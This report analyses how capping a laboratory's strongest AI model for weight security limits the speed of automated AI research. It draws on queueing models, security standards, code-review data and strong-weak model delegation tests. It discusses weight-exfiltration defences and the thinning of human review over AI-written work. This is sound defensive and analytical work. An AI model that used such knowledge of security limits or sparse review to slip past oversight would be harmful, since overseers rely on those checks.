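# How fast AI research can go when use of the strongest model is capped

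## Why a laboratory might cap its strongest model, and how AI research is divided up

The companies that build the largest AI models use them to help build the next ones, by writing code, setting up training runs, reading the results and suggesting what to try. A stronger model helps more with this work, but it is also worth more to a thief. A laboratory that takes theft seriously may therefore keep its best model on a small number of heavily guarded machines and give most of the research to weaker but still capable models, which it can run in large numbers because their theft would be a smaller loss. Since this fixes how much work the best model can do, the speed of research depends on which jobs only that model can do.

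In this report, the *frontier model* is a laboratory's most capable model, whether released or not. A *worker model* is a weaker model that does research tasks the frontier model sets or checks.

### What a thief would take

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called *weights*. Training adjusts billions of these weights, which hold what the model has learned. RAND (2024), an American policy research institute, devoted its report *Securing AI Model Weights* to protecting this file, largely because it is so expensive to make. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who steals the finished weights avoids that expense, as well as the data gathering and algorithmic work. The thief still needs chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which it may be possible to work out from the weights.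 RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments (about three quarters of a word each) that language models read and write.

A company that runs its model on its own computers can refuse requests and close accounts. Once outsiders have the weights, such safeguards are "effectively meaningless", the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos said in CBS News's *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Cappos was talking about models whose makers publish the weights, but the same applies to a stolen model.

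In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) name a laboratory close to fully automating AI research as a primary case for the strictest protection. They reason that, at that stage, more of a model's value comes from research inside the company and less from sales to customers. A rival state that stole the weights would in effect gain the laboratory's ability to do that research.

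### Few sites, well guarded

RAND sorts protection into five security levels, from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Starting at SL2, it recommends keeping few copies of the weights and centralizing them all on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access, because many other protections depend on this. For example, a security team cannot log every use of the weights if it does not know where all the copies are. A thief also needs only one copy, so good defenses around most copies do not help if another is less secure.

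The risk of theft rises quickly with the number of sites. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has an independent 1% chance per year of a successful theft. With five sites, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. With fifty, it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Real sites share software, suppliers and staff, so thefts are not independent, and the combined risk is lower than these figures for the same risk per site. But spreading the same guards and specialists across fifty sites also raises the risk at each one.

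Later guidance keeps the principle and adds isolation. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from the large laboratories. They put the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that itself has no outside connection. Each enclave sits in a single facility. A laboratory may have several enclaves but may not link them directly by network, and only tested and signed code may run inside them. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so that even an undetected thief could not get terabytes out in any useful time. Lower-risk models and the experiments that AI models conduct run outside the enclaves. To reduce outgoing data, Thiergart and colleagues suggest, among other things, that the guarded model send out high-level experiment plans for less capable models to carry out, which is almost exactly the division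 of labor described at the start.

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published in August, concludes that proven technology is enough to build SL5 facilities for running trained models. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND's researchers recommend it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software would not suit a research group that changes its code every day, which is one more reason to run the experiments elsewhere. NIST, the American standards agency, has also taken up the subject. An agenda from NIST (2026) for a July 2026 workshop lists talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3.

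Security in practice is well behind. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to a Reuters account in Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters could not confirm the story. Laboratories have begun to accept delays for the sake of security, though. Anthropic's chief executive announced in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect the weights better. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, on WPXI. Not everyone expects rivals to accept such delays. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote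 that the leading companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*.

It is unclear how tight a cap all this implies. The guidance restricts sites and outgoing data but doesn't require the number of machines to be small, so one enclave could in principle be an enormous building full of chips. Lead time would keep it small, at least at first. Thiergart and colleagues want construction to the standard of intelligence facilities, shielded racks for the machines that handle the weights, and chips with security features that manufacturers need years to develop. A laboratory that decides in a hurry to secure its best model this way will have little suitable capacity, but the cap may hardly affect one that started building three years earlier. The experts RAND interviewed also disagreed sharply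 about limits on output. Some thought such limits would barely affect legitimate use, and others expected them to harm it severely.

A cap also protects only the weights. In a follow-up report, RAND researchers found that algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, are harder to guard because they are spread across an organization. Worker models that carry out the frontier model's plans spread these insights further.

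### Copies, machines and sessions

A *frontier instance* is one running session of the frontier model. Each session has its own task and text, so for research purposes it amounts to a separate worker. Fifty copies of the model amount to far more than fifty workers, because operators run many sessions side by side on each copy. To produce a token, a machine has to read the model's weights from memory, and one reading can advance many sessions by a token each.

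Suppose a laboratory limits its strongest model to 50 serving machines, each a group of chips that holds one full copy of the model. If each machine runs 64 sessions at once, the laboratory has 50 × 64 = 3,200 frontier instances.

Sessions are also an imperfect unit, because their speed can change. If each of the 3,200 sessions writes 50 tokens a second, together they produce 160,000 a second, or 576 million an hour. If the machines are already at full capacity and the laboratory doubles the sessions to 128 per machine, each session slows to 25 tokens a second. The laboratory then has 6,400 frontier instances but still gets 576 million tokens an hour. The limit on work per hour therefore matters more for the pace of research than the limit on sessions, although a long chain of reasoning, where each step waits for the last, finishes sooner in a fast session. A *capacity cap* can be a fixed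 limit on either how many frontier instances may run or how much text they may process per hour.

The laboratory can set the cap on outgoing data well below the model's total output, because much of that output is private reasoning that nobody outside the enclave needs. At roughly four bytes a token, 576 million tokens an hour come to about 2.3 gigabytes. If all of that could leave, a thief who disguised the weights as ordinary output could get a two-terabyte file out in about 36 days. If only one token in twenty has to leave, the cap can be twenty times lower, and the same theft would take about two years. Thiergart and colleagues also list stripping the reasoning from answers before they cross the boundary as a security measure. A cap that low suits work in which long reasoning produces a few lines, such as a plan or a verdict on a result, but it is much less suited to writing long programs.

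### One turn of the research cycle

Whether a laboratory can use a frontier model only to plan research and judge results depends on what AI research consists of. For example, a laboratory might want to know whether training a model twice on the best texts helps more than adding new texts of lower quality.

Somebody first has to pick this question over a few hundred others and design an experiment. A full-size training run is too expensive for a first look, so the researcher chooses smaller models, decides how many runs to make and which to compare, and settles in advance what difference would count as a result. Someone writes the code that prepares the two sets of texts and trains the models. Someone also watches the runs, because machines fail and training can go wrong halfway. Then the researcher has to interpret the results. The models that saw the good texts twice score one point higher,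 which may be a real effect, chance, a bug, or a sign that some test questions had slipped into the repeated texts. Finally, the researcher decides whether to try a larger run, repeat the experiment, or move on to a different question.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the cycle down much further. Modeled on a US government database of occupations, it sorts the work of a leading laboratory into six categories and more than sixty tasks. One category, "Run", covers monitoring runs in progress, maintaining the hardware and keeping deployed models available. Epoch AI then rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it from end to end with little or no human involvement. At grade 3, the AI does large parts of the task while a human makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At grade 4, the AI completes most of the task from a general request, and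 the human supervises, corrects and approves. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective, but the scale is useful here because it can also describe how work is split between the frontier model and the worker models, with the frontier model in the human's role and the workers in the AI's.

Writing code and running experiments look like the easiest steps to hand to workers, because crashes are obvious, tests catch many other errors, and a stalled run shows up on a chart. Choosing the question, interpreting the results and deciding what to do next seem better suited to the frontier model, since a bad choice there produces no error message. Experiment design falls somewhere in between.

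The line between the frontier model's work and the workers' is blurry, though. A subtle bug in a worker's code can produce a plausible but wrong answer, and checking it then takes as much judgment as choosing the question did. Workers can also draft fifty candidate questions and leave the frontier model only to pick one. Epoch AI split tasks that involve "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, more finely than other tasks because people disagree about them. It also warns that future AI systems may make progress in ways that do not resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

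The *frontier share* is the part of the work on a research result that only the frontier model can do well enough. Better workers reduce this share, while careless ones increase it because someone has to find their mistakes.

### Computing power, taste and volume

The cycle uses computing power in two ways. *Inference compute* runs trained models, including the AI researchers themselves, both frontier and worker models. *Experiment compute* is used for the training runs and tests that make up the research. Many chips can serve either purpose, so a laboratory that doubles its workers may have to take the chips from its experiments. Most experiments can run outside the enclave, but fine-tuning the frontier model or studying its internal workings requires the weights, so that work has to happen inside, where it competes with the frontier instances for guarded machines.

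A laboratory's computing power supports both research taste and experiment volume. *Research taste* is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. *Experiment volume* is the number of experiments run in a given time, whatever their quality. If the frontier model has the best research taste in the laboratory, a capacity cap fixes the supply of that taste. Experiment volume can still grow as long as there are chips to run more experiments.

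A made-up example shows how the number of experiments trades off against how well they are chosen. A laboratory runs 100 experiments a week, all chosen by the frontier model, and one in ten is useful, so it gets ten useful results. It then adds workers and runs 1,000 experiments a week, most of them chosen by the workers. If one in fifty is now useful, the laboratory gets twenty useful results, twice as many from ten times the experiments. If only one in a hundred is useful, it gets the same ten results as before and has wasted the extra chips.

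A laboratory might hold its frontier instances at 3,200 while its workers multiply tenfold and then a hundredfold. If every result needs some of a frontier instance's time, Amdahl's law (a formula for how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster) and queueing theory (the mathematics of waiting lines) both predict a limit on how fast research can go. People disagree about whether every result needs that time, and how much.

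## A worked pipeline with a fixed number of frontier instances

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory's cap allows 100 frontier instances, while worker instances and chips for experiments are plentiful. A frontier instance spends half an hour planning each experiment. A worker instance then takes 19 hours to write the code, run it and gather the results, and a frontier instance spends another half hour reviewing them. Each experiment uses 1 *frontier hour* (one frontier instance working for one hour) and 19 *worker hours*, so its frontier share is 1/20, or 5%. At 50 tokens a second, a frontier instance produces 180,000 tokens in an hour, or roughly 135,000 words.

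That 5% sets one limit on how soon a single experiment can finish and another on how many experiments the laboratory can finish per hour.

### How fast one experiment can go

If the laboratory switches to workers that are ten times faster, the 19 worker hours shrink to 1.9. The frontier hour doesn't change, so the experiment takes 2.9 hours instead of 20, which is 6.9 times faster. With workers a hundred times faster, it takes 1.19 hours, which is 16.8 times faster. Even if the workers took no time, the frontier hour would remain, so the experiment can never go more than 20 times faster.

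In general, let *f* be the share of the original time that does not speed up, and let everything else go *s* times faster. The total time falls from 1 to f + (1 − f)/s, which gives

speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

As *s* grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the speedup approaches 1/f. The maximum speedup is 100-fold for a frontier share of 1%, 20-fold for 5%, and fourfold for 25%. Making the workers faster also brings diminishing returns. With a 5% share, doubling their speed makes the experiment 1.9 times faster, but going from workers that are a hundred times faster to infinitely fast ones adds another 19%.

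This formula is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, although Amdahl (1967) contains no equations. In that paper, Amdahl argued against the fashion for building computers from many processors working in parallel. For about ten years, some 40% of the instructions in production runs had gone to "data management housekeeping", which appeared to be inherently sequential. A specialized machine might halve that share, but Amdahl thought it very unlikely that it could be cut by two-thirds. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one. Amdahl concluded that effort on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much.

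### How many experiments can finish in an hour

During the 19 hours a worker spends on one experiment, the frontier instance that planned it can plan and review others. Amdahl's law does not account for this because it assumes a job of fixed size. In a note to a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out that the sequential part can become negligible when the problem grows along with the computer. A laboratory with hundreds of open questions is in that position, and it cares about *throughput*, the number of accepted research results per unit of time.

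Let *N* be the number of experiments in progress. If none of them ever has to wait, each takes 20 hours and the laboratory finishes N/20 an hour. But 100 frontier instances supply only 100 frontier hours every hour, and each experiment uses one of them. So

throughput ≤ min(N/20, 100) per hour.

With 200 experiments in progress, the laboratory finishes at most 10 an hour, and on average 90 of its frontier instances are idle. With 1,000 in progress, it finishes up to 50 an hour. With 2,000, it reaches 100 an hour, and adding more experiments or workers does not raise that rate.

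The formula is a version of one in *Bounds on Performance*, a textbook chapter on estimating the capacity of computer systems. There, jobs use several devices, such as a processor and a disk, and the device each job needs longest sets the ceiling. The chapter's warning about "the futility of improving any center but the bottleneck" applies when the load is heavy. With workers ten times faster, the laboratory could reach its ceiling with 290 experiments in progress instead of 2,000, but the ceiling would stay at 100 an hour. Faster workers still help a laboratory that has few experiments under way.

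One of the chapter's cases shows how an upgrade can make a system slower. An insurance company with twenty sites wanted to replace its computers and expected one candidate, the IBM 8130, to perform 1.5 to 2 times better. The new machine cut disk time per transaction from 4.0 seconds to 1.9, but its slightly slower processor raised processor time, which was already the bottleneck, from 4.6 seconds to 5.1. With about fifteen or more terminals in use, the new machine would have been slower than the old one. A laboratory could make the same mistake by adopting a worker model that is twice as fast but writes messier reports. If review then takes 36 minutes instead of 30, each experiment uses 1.1 frontier hours and the ceiling drops from 100 experiments an hour to 91.

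### Rework

So far, every experiment has passed review. The *rework rate* is the share of worker results that fail review and must be redone. Suppose it is 40%, and each new attempt needs a new plan, another 19 worker hours and another review. Of every 100 experiments, 40 fail once, 16 of those fail a second time, about 6 fail a third time, and so on. Getting 100 accepted results therefore takes 100 + 40 + 16 + 6.4 + ... ≈ 167 attempts, or 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67 attempts per result.

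Each accepted result now takes 1.67 frontier hours, so the ceiling falls from 100 accepted results an hour to 60. The laboratory can buy more workers to make up for the wasted worker hours, but it cannot buy more frontier hours. Weak workers therefore use up frontier hours, which delegating work to them was meant to save.

How much frontier time returned results use depends on what went wrong. If the plan was sound and only the execution failed, the half hour of planning is not repeated. An accepted result then takes 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.67 = 1.33 frontier hours, and the ceiling is 75 accepted results an hour. If workers perform so badly that review returns 70% of their results, and every return needs a new plan, the ceiling is 30 an hour.

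This changes which worker model is the better choice. A model that cuts the rework rate from 40% to 20% raises the ceiling from 60 to 80, while one that works twice as fast with a 40% rework rate leaves it at 60. A laboratory near its ceiling should therefore prefer a slower model that needs less rework to a faster one that needs more. The calculation also assumes that review catches every faulty result and never rejects a sound one. Real review makes both kinds of mistake, and a faulty result that gets through can waste the experiments that build on it.

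### Waiting for a free instance

The ceiling is what is possible when work arrives at a perfectly even rate. Real experiments finish at irregular times, so sometimes results have to wait because every frontier instance is busy, and at other times instances sit idle.

Under Little's law, the average number of items in a system (L) equals the rate at which they arrive (λ) times the average time each one spends there (W), or L = λW (*Little's Law*, 2026). Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, apply it to a wine rack that holds about 160 bottles and whose owner buys eight a month. The average bottle therefore stays 160/8 = 20 months, which can be calculated without recording when she drank each one. The law holds for any pattern of arrivals, any number of servers and any order of service, as long as the system is stable. *Little’s Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* adds that the relation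 is exact over a finite period, so a laboratory could apply it to a month of its own logs.

If the laboratory keeps 3,000 experiments in progress and finishes 100 an hour, the average experiment takes 3,000/100 = 30 hours. Work takes up 20 of those hours, and the experiment spends the other 10 waiting for a frontier instance. The extra 1,000 experiments cause this delay and do not increase the number finished per hour.

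Below the ceiling, the wait depends on *utilization*, the share of time a limited resource is busy. The simplest model, called the M/M/1 queue, has a single server. University of Bristol's *Simple queueing models* (2012) sets out its assumptions: jobs arrive at random at a steady average rate, the server takes them in order, and job lengths are random, following an exponential distribution in which most jobs are short and a few are very long.

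The average wait follows in two steps. Measure time in units of the average job, and call the utilization *u*. A newly arrived job finds, on average, L jobs ahead of it, and each needs one unit of time. That includes the job already under way, because with an exponential distribution the expected time remaining is the same however long the job has been running. So the wait is L. By Little's law, L equals the arrival rate, which in these units is *u*, times the total time in the system, which is the wait plus one. Hence wait = u × (wait + 1), which gives

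wait = u/(1 − u) job lengths.

At 80% utilization the average wait is 4 job lengths, and at 95% it is 19. In the laboratory, a job is one visit to a frontier instance for planning or review, averaging half an hour. In an enclave with a single frontier instance at 95% utilization, the average wait would be 9.5 hours per visit. Each experiment makes two visits, so it would take 39 hours instead of 20.

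With 100 instances sharing one queue, the average waits are very different. The table gives them in job lengths, under the same assumptions.

| Frontier instances sharing a queue | 80% utilization | 95% utilization | 99% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 19 | 99 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 9.6 |
| 100 | under 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

At 95% utilization, a visit in the pool of 100 waits about three minutes, because with 100 instances working on half-hour jobs, one comes free about every 18 seconds. *Understanding the Efficiency of Multi-Server Service Systems* describes this economy of scale, in which larger pools can run at higher utilization for the same quality of service. It also finds that more irregular arrivals or job lengths reduce the utilization a system can sustain. Conversely, if every visit took exactly half an hour, the average wait at a single instance would be half what the formula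 gives.

In a small enclave, delays become a problem long before throughput reaches its ceiling. To keep waits tolerable, operators must leave the instance idle perhaps a fifth of the time, which cuts output by a fifth. A large enclave can run at almost full capacity with hardly any waiting, so only the ceiling limits its output.

The gain from size depends on all instances sharing one queue. *Pooled vs. Separate Queues* (2026) compares one shared line with a separate line for each server, where customers pick a line at random and cannot switch. Waits are always shorter with the shared line, often by a factor of two or more at moderate utilization, because with separate lines one server can be idle while customers wait for another. This matters for secure facilities because Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard forbids direct network links between enclaves. If a laboratory splits its 100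 instances among ten enclaves and ties each research team to one enclave, the average wait at 95% utilization rises from 3 minutes to about 50. A dispatcher outside the enclaves would avoid most of this increase by sending each job to an enclave with a free instance, if it can send the job's files too.

### What the ceiling takes for granted

*Bounds on Performance* states that its limits rest on a single assumption, that the time a job needs at each stage does not depend on how many other jobs are in the system or where they are. This is doubtful for research, where having more jobs could lengthen or shorten the time each one needs. With 2,000 experiments in progress, a frontier instance planning the next one has to spend time keeping track of what the others are testing to avoid repeating them. But reviewing fifty similar experiments may take far less than fifty times as long as reviewing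 one.

The pipeline also assumes that all accepted results are equally valuable and that frontier hours run out before anything else. The chips for experiments may run out first, and then extra frontier hours would not help. The half hours are averages across jobs that range from rejecting a crashed run, which takes a minute, to checking a surprising improvement, which may be worth a day.

None of this removes the ceiling as long as every result needs some frontier time, but a laboratory can change the quantities that determine how high the ceiling is.

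### Ways to raise the ceiling

The pipeline with a 40% rework rate accepts 60 results an hour, all of them sound. Reviewing only a sample would save frontier time. If frontier instances plan every experiment but review only one in five, each experiment uses 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 frontier hours, and the laboratory can run 167 an hour. It reviews 33 of these and accepts 20. It accepts the other 133 unseen, of which 80 are sound and 53 are faulty. The output of sound results rises from 60 an hour to 100, but about a third of all accepted results are now faulty.

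Whether that is an improvement depends on how the laboratory uses the results. Errors do little harm if the results feed a search in which the laboratory retests the best few candidates, but they do severe damage if each result decides what fifty later experiments will assume. Sampling 800 results a day for review is enough to measure a 40% error rate to within three or four percentage points, but it cannot identify which of the unreviewed results are wrong. A sensible laboratory would therefore review the results that other work depends on.

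Automatic checks are more attractive where they exist. Suppose tests catch three quarters of the faulty results before a frontier instance sees them, and the worker tries again with the same plan. Of every 100 attempts, 60 sound results and 10 faulty ones now pass the tests. Review then sends back only one in seven, an accepted result takes 1.17 frontier hours, and the ceiling rises from 60 to 86. Worker time per accepted result stays at 31.7 hours, because the workers make as many attempts as before and the tests only detect failures sooner. However, the errors easiest to test for, such as crashes and wrong file formats, are also the ones a reviewer would have rejected in a minute, so catching them automatically saves little frontier time.

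Shorter reviews also raise the ceiling. If workers arrange their evidence so that a review takes 15 minutes instead of 30, it goes from 60 to 80. Programmers already use AI this way. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers had used AI to understand proposed code changes or to guide their review. The risk is that a worker that misinterprets its own experiment will also write a misleading summary of it.

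A laboratory can also delegate larger tasks. If one plan for five related experiments takes 45 minutes and one review of all five takes 75 minutes, the five experiments use 2 frontier hours, and the laboratory can complete 250 experiments an hour before rework. Even if review sends back half of the bundles in full, 125 experiments an hour get through. Bundling stops being worthwhile only when review returns more than about three quarters of the bundles. This is a wide margin, but the workers now have to decide what to do when the second experiment contradicts the first, and a bad plan spoils five experiments instead of one. Researchers have begun to measure how much this kind of delegation reduces frontier use.

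The remaining way to raise the ceiling is to use better workers. At a rework rate of 10%, the ceiling is 90. If the workers can also draft the plans, so that a frontier instance spends six minutes approving one instead of half an hour writing it, an accepted result takes 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 frontier hours and the ceiling is 150. Better workers improve more steps of the cycle at once than any other change. But a worker model this good is worth stealing, so at some point the laboratory has to put it under the same security as the frontier model, and its use is then capped too.

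### A review step under load

Software companies have recently run something close to this experiment, with human reviewers as the scarce resource and AI tools as the plentiful one. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure of output was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

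The company met its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI authorship. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment, so the increase did not come from reading code twice as fast. The share of pull requests that received a review with at least one human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Because volume had tripled, the total number of commented reviews still rose to around 1.7 times its earlier level, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. Much like the frontier hours in the pipeline, careful review was in roughly fixed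 supply per reviewer, however much work arrived.

The company kept output rising by merging more work without human review, which was the bottleneck. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with commented reviews took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold rose to about 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because fewer of them were reviewed carefully.

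The results on quality are the most interesting for a capped laboratory, and they are better than one might fear. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge, but they did not go through more rounds of revision, so there was no sign of the rework that is so harmful in the pipeline. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that these measures do not capture outages, undiscovered defects or code that will be hard to maintain.

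If careful review of most changes was adding little, a laboratory could probably check only a sample of its results and lose little. But it would be a mistake to rely too heavily on this.

People usually notice when software breaks, and a team can undo a bad change in minutes, but a wrong conclusion about which training method works better may go unnoticed for months. The company was also an unusually favorable case, and its developers chose when to adopt the tools.

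Other evidence suggests that the pattern is common and that AI review only partly relieves the pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the code repositories of 224 organizations that work on AI. Human reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines fell for every type of pull request. AI-written pull requests were typically about 8 percentage points less likely than others to receive a human review. That gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so very active contributors may account for it. The results in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* do not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulties of higher volume. The interviews suggest that teams adopt AI review because they already have too much to read.

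### Whether Amdahl's law applies to AI research

All of this assumes that research time divides into parts and that the part that doesn't speed up limits the overall speedup. Forecasters have argued about whether AI research works this way, most famously over AI 2027, a 2025 forecast in which AI speeds up AI research fivefold once it can do all of a laboratory's coding, 25-fold once it can do the best human researcher's job, and eventually 2,000-fold.

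The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that gains of this size require almost every activity in the process to speed up. It argues that Amdahl's law often becomes a limit when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast. AI research also involves many activities besides experiments, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. In the discussion under the essay, its author imagined 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is superb at 150 of them, good at 40 and no help with the last 10, then at least 1% of the work does not speed up, and research can go at most 100 times faster.

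AI 2027 had anticipated the objection with the example of an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but does nothing to speed up carrying them out, when carrying them out takes half of researchers' time. Amdahl's law would allow at most a twofold gain. But if the experiments are much better chosen, researchers learn more from each one, and progress can more than double even though the experiments take as long as ever. The essay replies that this works only if progress equals the quality of the choices multiplied by the speed of the work. When research involves many different activities, excellence at one does not always make up for slowness in another. The essay also predicts that AI will become good at choosing experiments well after it becomes good at carrying them out.

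Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a different argument against the objection. AI 2027 defines its automated researcher as better than the best humans at the whole job, so no activity remains at which AI is useless. Such researchers might also be 30 times as fast as humans and 30 times as numerous. Even an activity at which they were only as good as a human, and which gained nothing from extra copies, would go 30 times faster. Greenblatt compared this to pure mathematics, assuming for the sake of argument that it needs no computing power. A billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times faster, would surely speed it up more than a thousandfold. On this view, the only bottlenecks that matter are outside the researchers, above all the computing power for experiments.

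The essay's author largely conceded, agreeing that the Amdahl argument had depended on a misreading of AI 2027's definitions, but still had a doubt about the period before AI is good at everything. If AI systems choose experiments badly, the author wrote, even a large number of very fast systems might not be worth much, and people would still have to choose the experiments.

That doubt matters more for a laboratory under a cap than it did in the original debate. Greenblatt's reply depends on having researchers that are both good at every task and available in any number. Under a cap, the laboratory can run only a limited number of frontier instances, and its more numerous workers can't do every task well. As long as some step needs the frontier model, the laboratory is in the situation the essay described, even if its best model would qualify as a fully automated researcher.

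AI 2027's own answer works better under the cap, because the ceiling of 60 results an hour doesn't limit how much each result is worth. If a new frontier model picks experiments that are three times as informative, the laboratory learns as much from 60 results as it used to from 180, with the same 100 instances. How far this can go is uncertain. Greenblatt thought that much better research taste and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of experiment compute more than 100 times as useful. That figure is an extrapolation from a guess that the median employee of an AI company is about ten times worse at using compute than the best one.

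## Tests of strong models directing weaker ones

The pipeline assumed that an experiment needs one frontier hour in twenty, which was an invented figure. Researchers have begun to measure how low the figure can go. They put a strong model in charge of a weaker one and count how much each does. The strong models in these tests stand in for the frontier model, and the weak ones for the workers. Most of these models run as *agents*, meaning they use tools such as a search engine or a command line over many steps.

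### A manager that never sees the code

*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. Each task requires a code change and counts as solved only if the project's tests pass afterwards. The strong model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the weak one was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

In the main arrangement, the strong model is a manager that can only read and write text. It reads the problem report and sends out two or three questions about the code. Worker sessions look up the answers in parallel and report back in prose. After at most three rounds, the manager must write a plan, if possible with the exact changes to make. A worker then edits the code and the manager reviews the result, for up to three attempts. On the first attempt the worker may use its own judgment, but on later ones it must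 follow the manager's corrections exactly.

Liu compared this with four simpler or weaker arrangements. The token counts are Liu's estimates from typical prompt sizes and session lengths.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Strong-model tokens per task | Weak-model tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong manager, weak worker | 124 of 200 (62%) | 6,600 | 60,000 |
| Strong model alone | 120 of 200 (60%) | 30,000 | 0 |
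| Weak worker, strong reviewer | 106 of 199 (53%) | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Weak model alone | 101 of 200 (51%) | 0 | 15,000 |
| Weak manager, weak worker | 21 of 50 (42%) | 0 | 75,000 |

When the strong model managed the weak worker, the pair did about as well as the strong model alone, and the strong model handled about a fifth as many tokens. The pair solved four more tasks, but that difference could easily be chance. Liu chose some of the pipeline's rules by trying variants on 50 of the tasks, which may have inflated the pair's score. But the results were also nearly equal on the other 150 tasks, where the pair solved 92 and the strong model alone solved 91.

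A strong model that only reviewed finished work added very little. Liu concludes that the manager's value lies in directing the work through its questions and plan, but some of it also seems to come from responding well to a failed attempt. On the 50 tuning tasks, the full pipeline solved 64% when the worker was free at first and had to follow corrections strictly later, compared with 52% when it had to follow instructions strictly every time and 54% when it was free every time. Liu warns that identical setups can differ by ten points on samples this small.

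The weak manager and its worker solved 42% of their 50 tasks, one task fewer than the weak model solved alone (44%). That difference is weak evidence for Liu's claim that structure without a stronger manager does harm. A safer conclusion is that the weak pair used five times as many tokens without solving more tasks. The manager wrote plausible plans that named nonexistent files or missed the cause of the problem, and the worker carried them out as written.

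### What the saving is worth under a cap

Suppose the pipeline's 100 frontier instances, which together write 18 million tokens an hour, worked on tasks like Liu's. Working alone, they could attempt 600 tasks an hour and solve 360. As managers, they could attempt about 2,700 an hour and solve about 1,700, 4.7 times as many. Keeping up with them would take about 900 worker instances of the same speed.

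The real gain is probably smaller, because Liu's estimates seem to combine the tokens a model reads with the tokens it writes, and writing takes much more machine time per token. A manager writes a larger share of its tokens, in plans and corrections, than a model working alone, which mostly reads files.

Tasks solved per frontier token is also a slightly misleading measure, because the weak model solves half of the tasks without help. The reviewer looks best by that measure because it uses so few tokens. A better measure is the number of frontier tokens used for each task solved beyond what the weak model solves alone. Over 200 tasks, the manager used about 1.3 million frontier tokens and the pair solved 23 more tasks than the weak model alone, or 57,000 tokens for each extra task. The reviewer used 120,000 for each, and the strong model working alone used 316,000. These figures are rough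 because they rest on so few extra tasks, but a laboratory with a fixed supply of frontier tokens would get the most from them by using them to direct a weaker model.

### A strong planner that did not delegate

Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, got a result that seems to point the other way. They tested a two-role system on 199 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts. A planner breaks up the question and passes it to a solver, which has search tools. They tried nine models in each role and ran all 81 combinations.

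The best combination used Ministral 3 8B, a small, cheap model, as the planner and Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the nine models, as the solver. It answered 74.27% of the questions correctly, compared with 31.71% when Opus filled both roles. All nine combinations with Opus as planner scored about 32%, whichever model was the solver, and were among the worst eleven.

The solver made no difference because the planner rarely called it. In seven of those nine combinations, according to the logs, the planner never did. Opus answered from memory instead of passing the question on. The two figures therefore in effect compare Opus with search tools to Opus without them, and provide almost no evidence of how well Opus plans.

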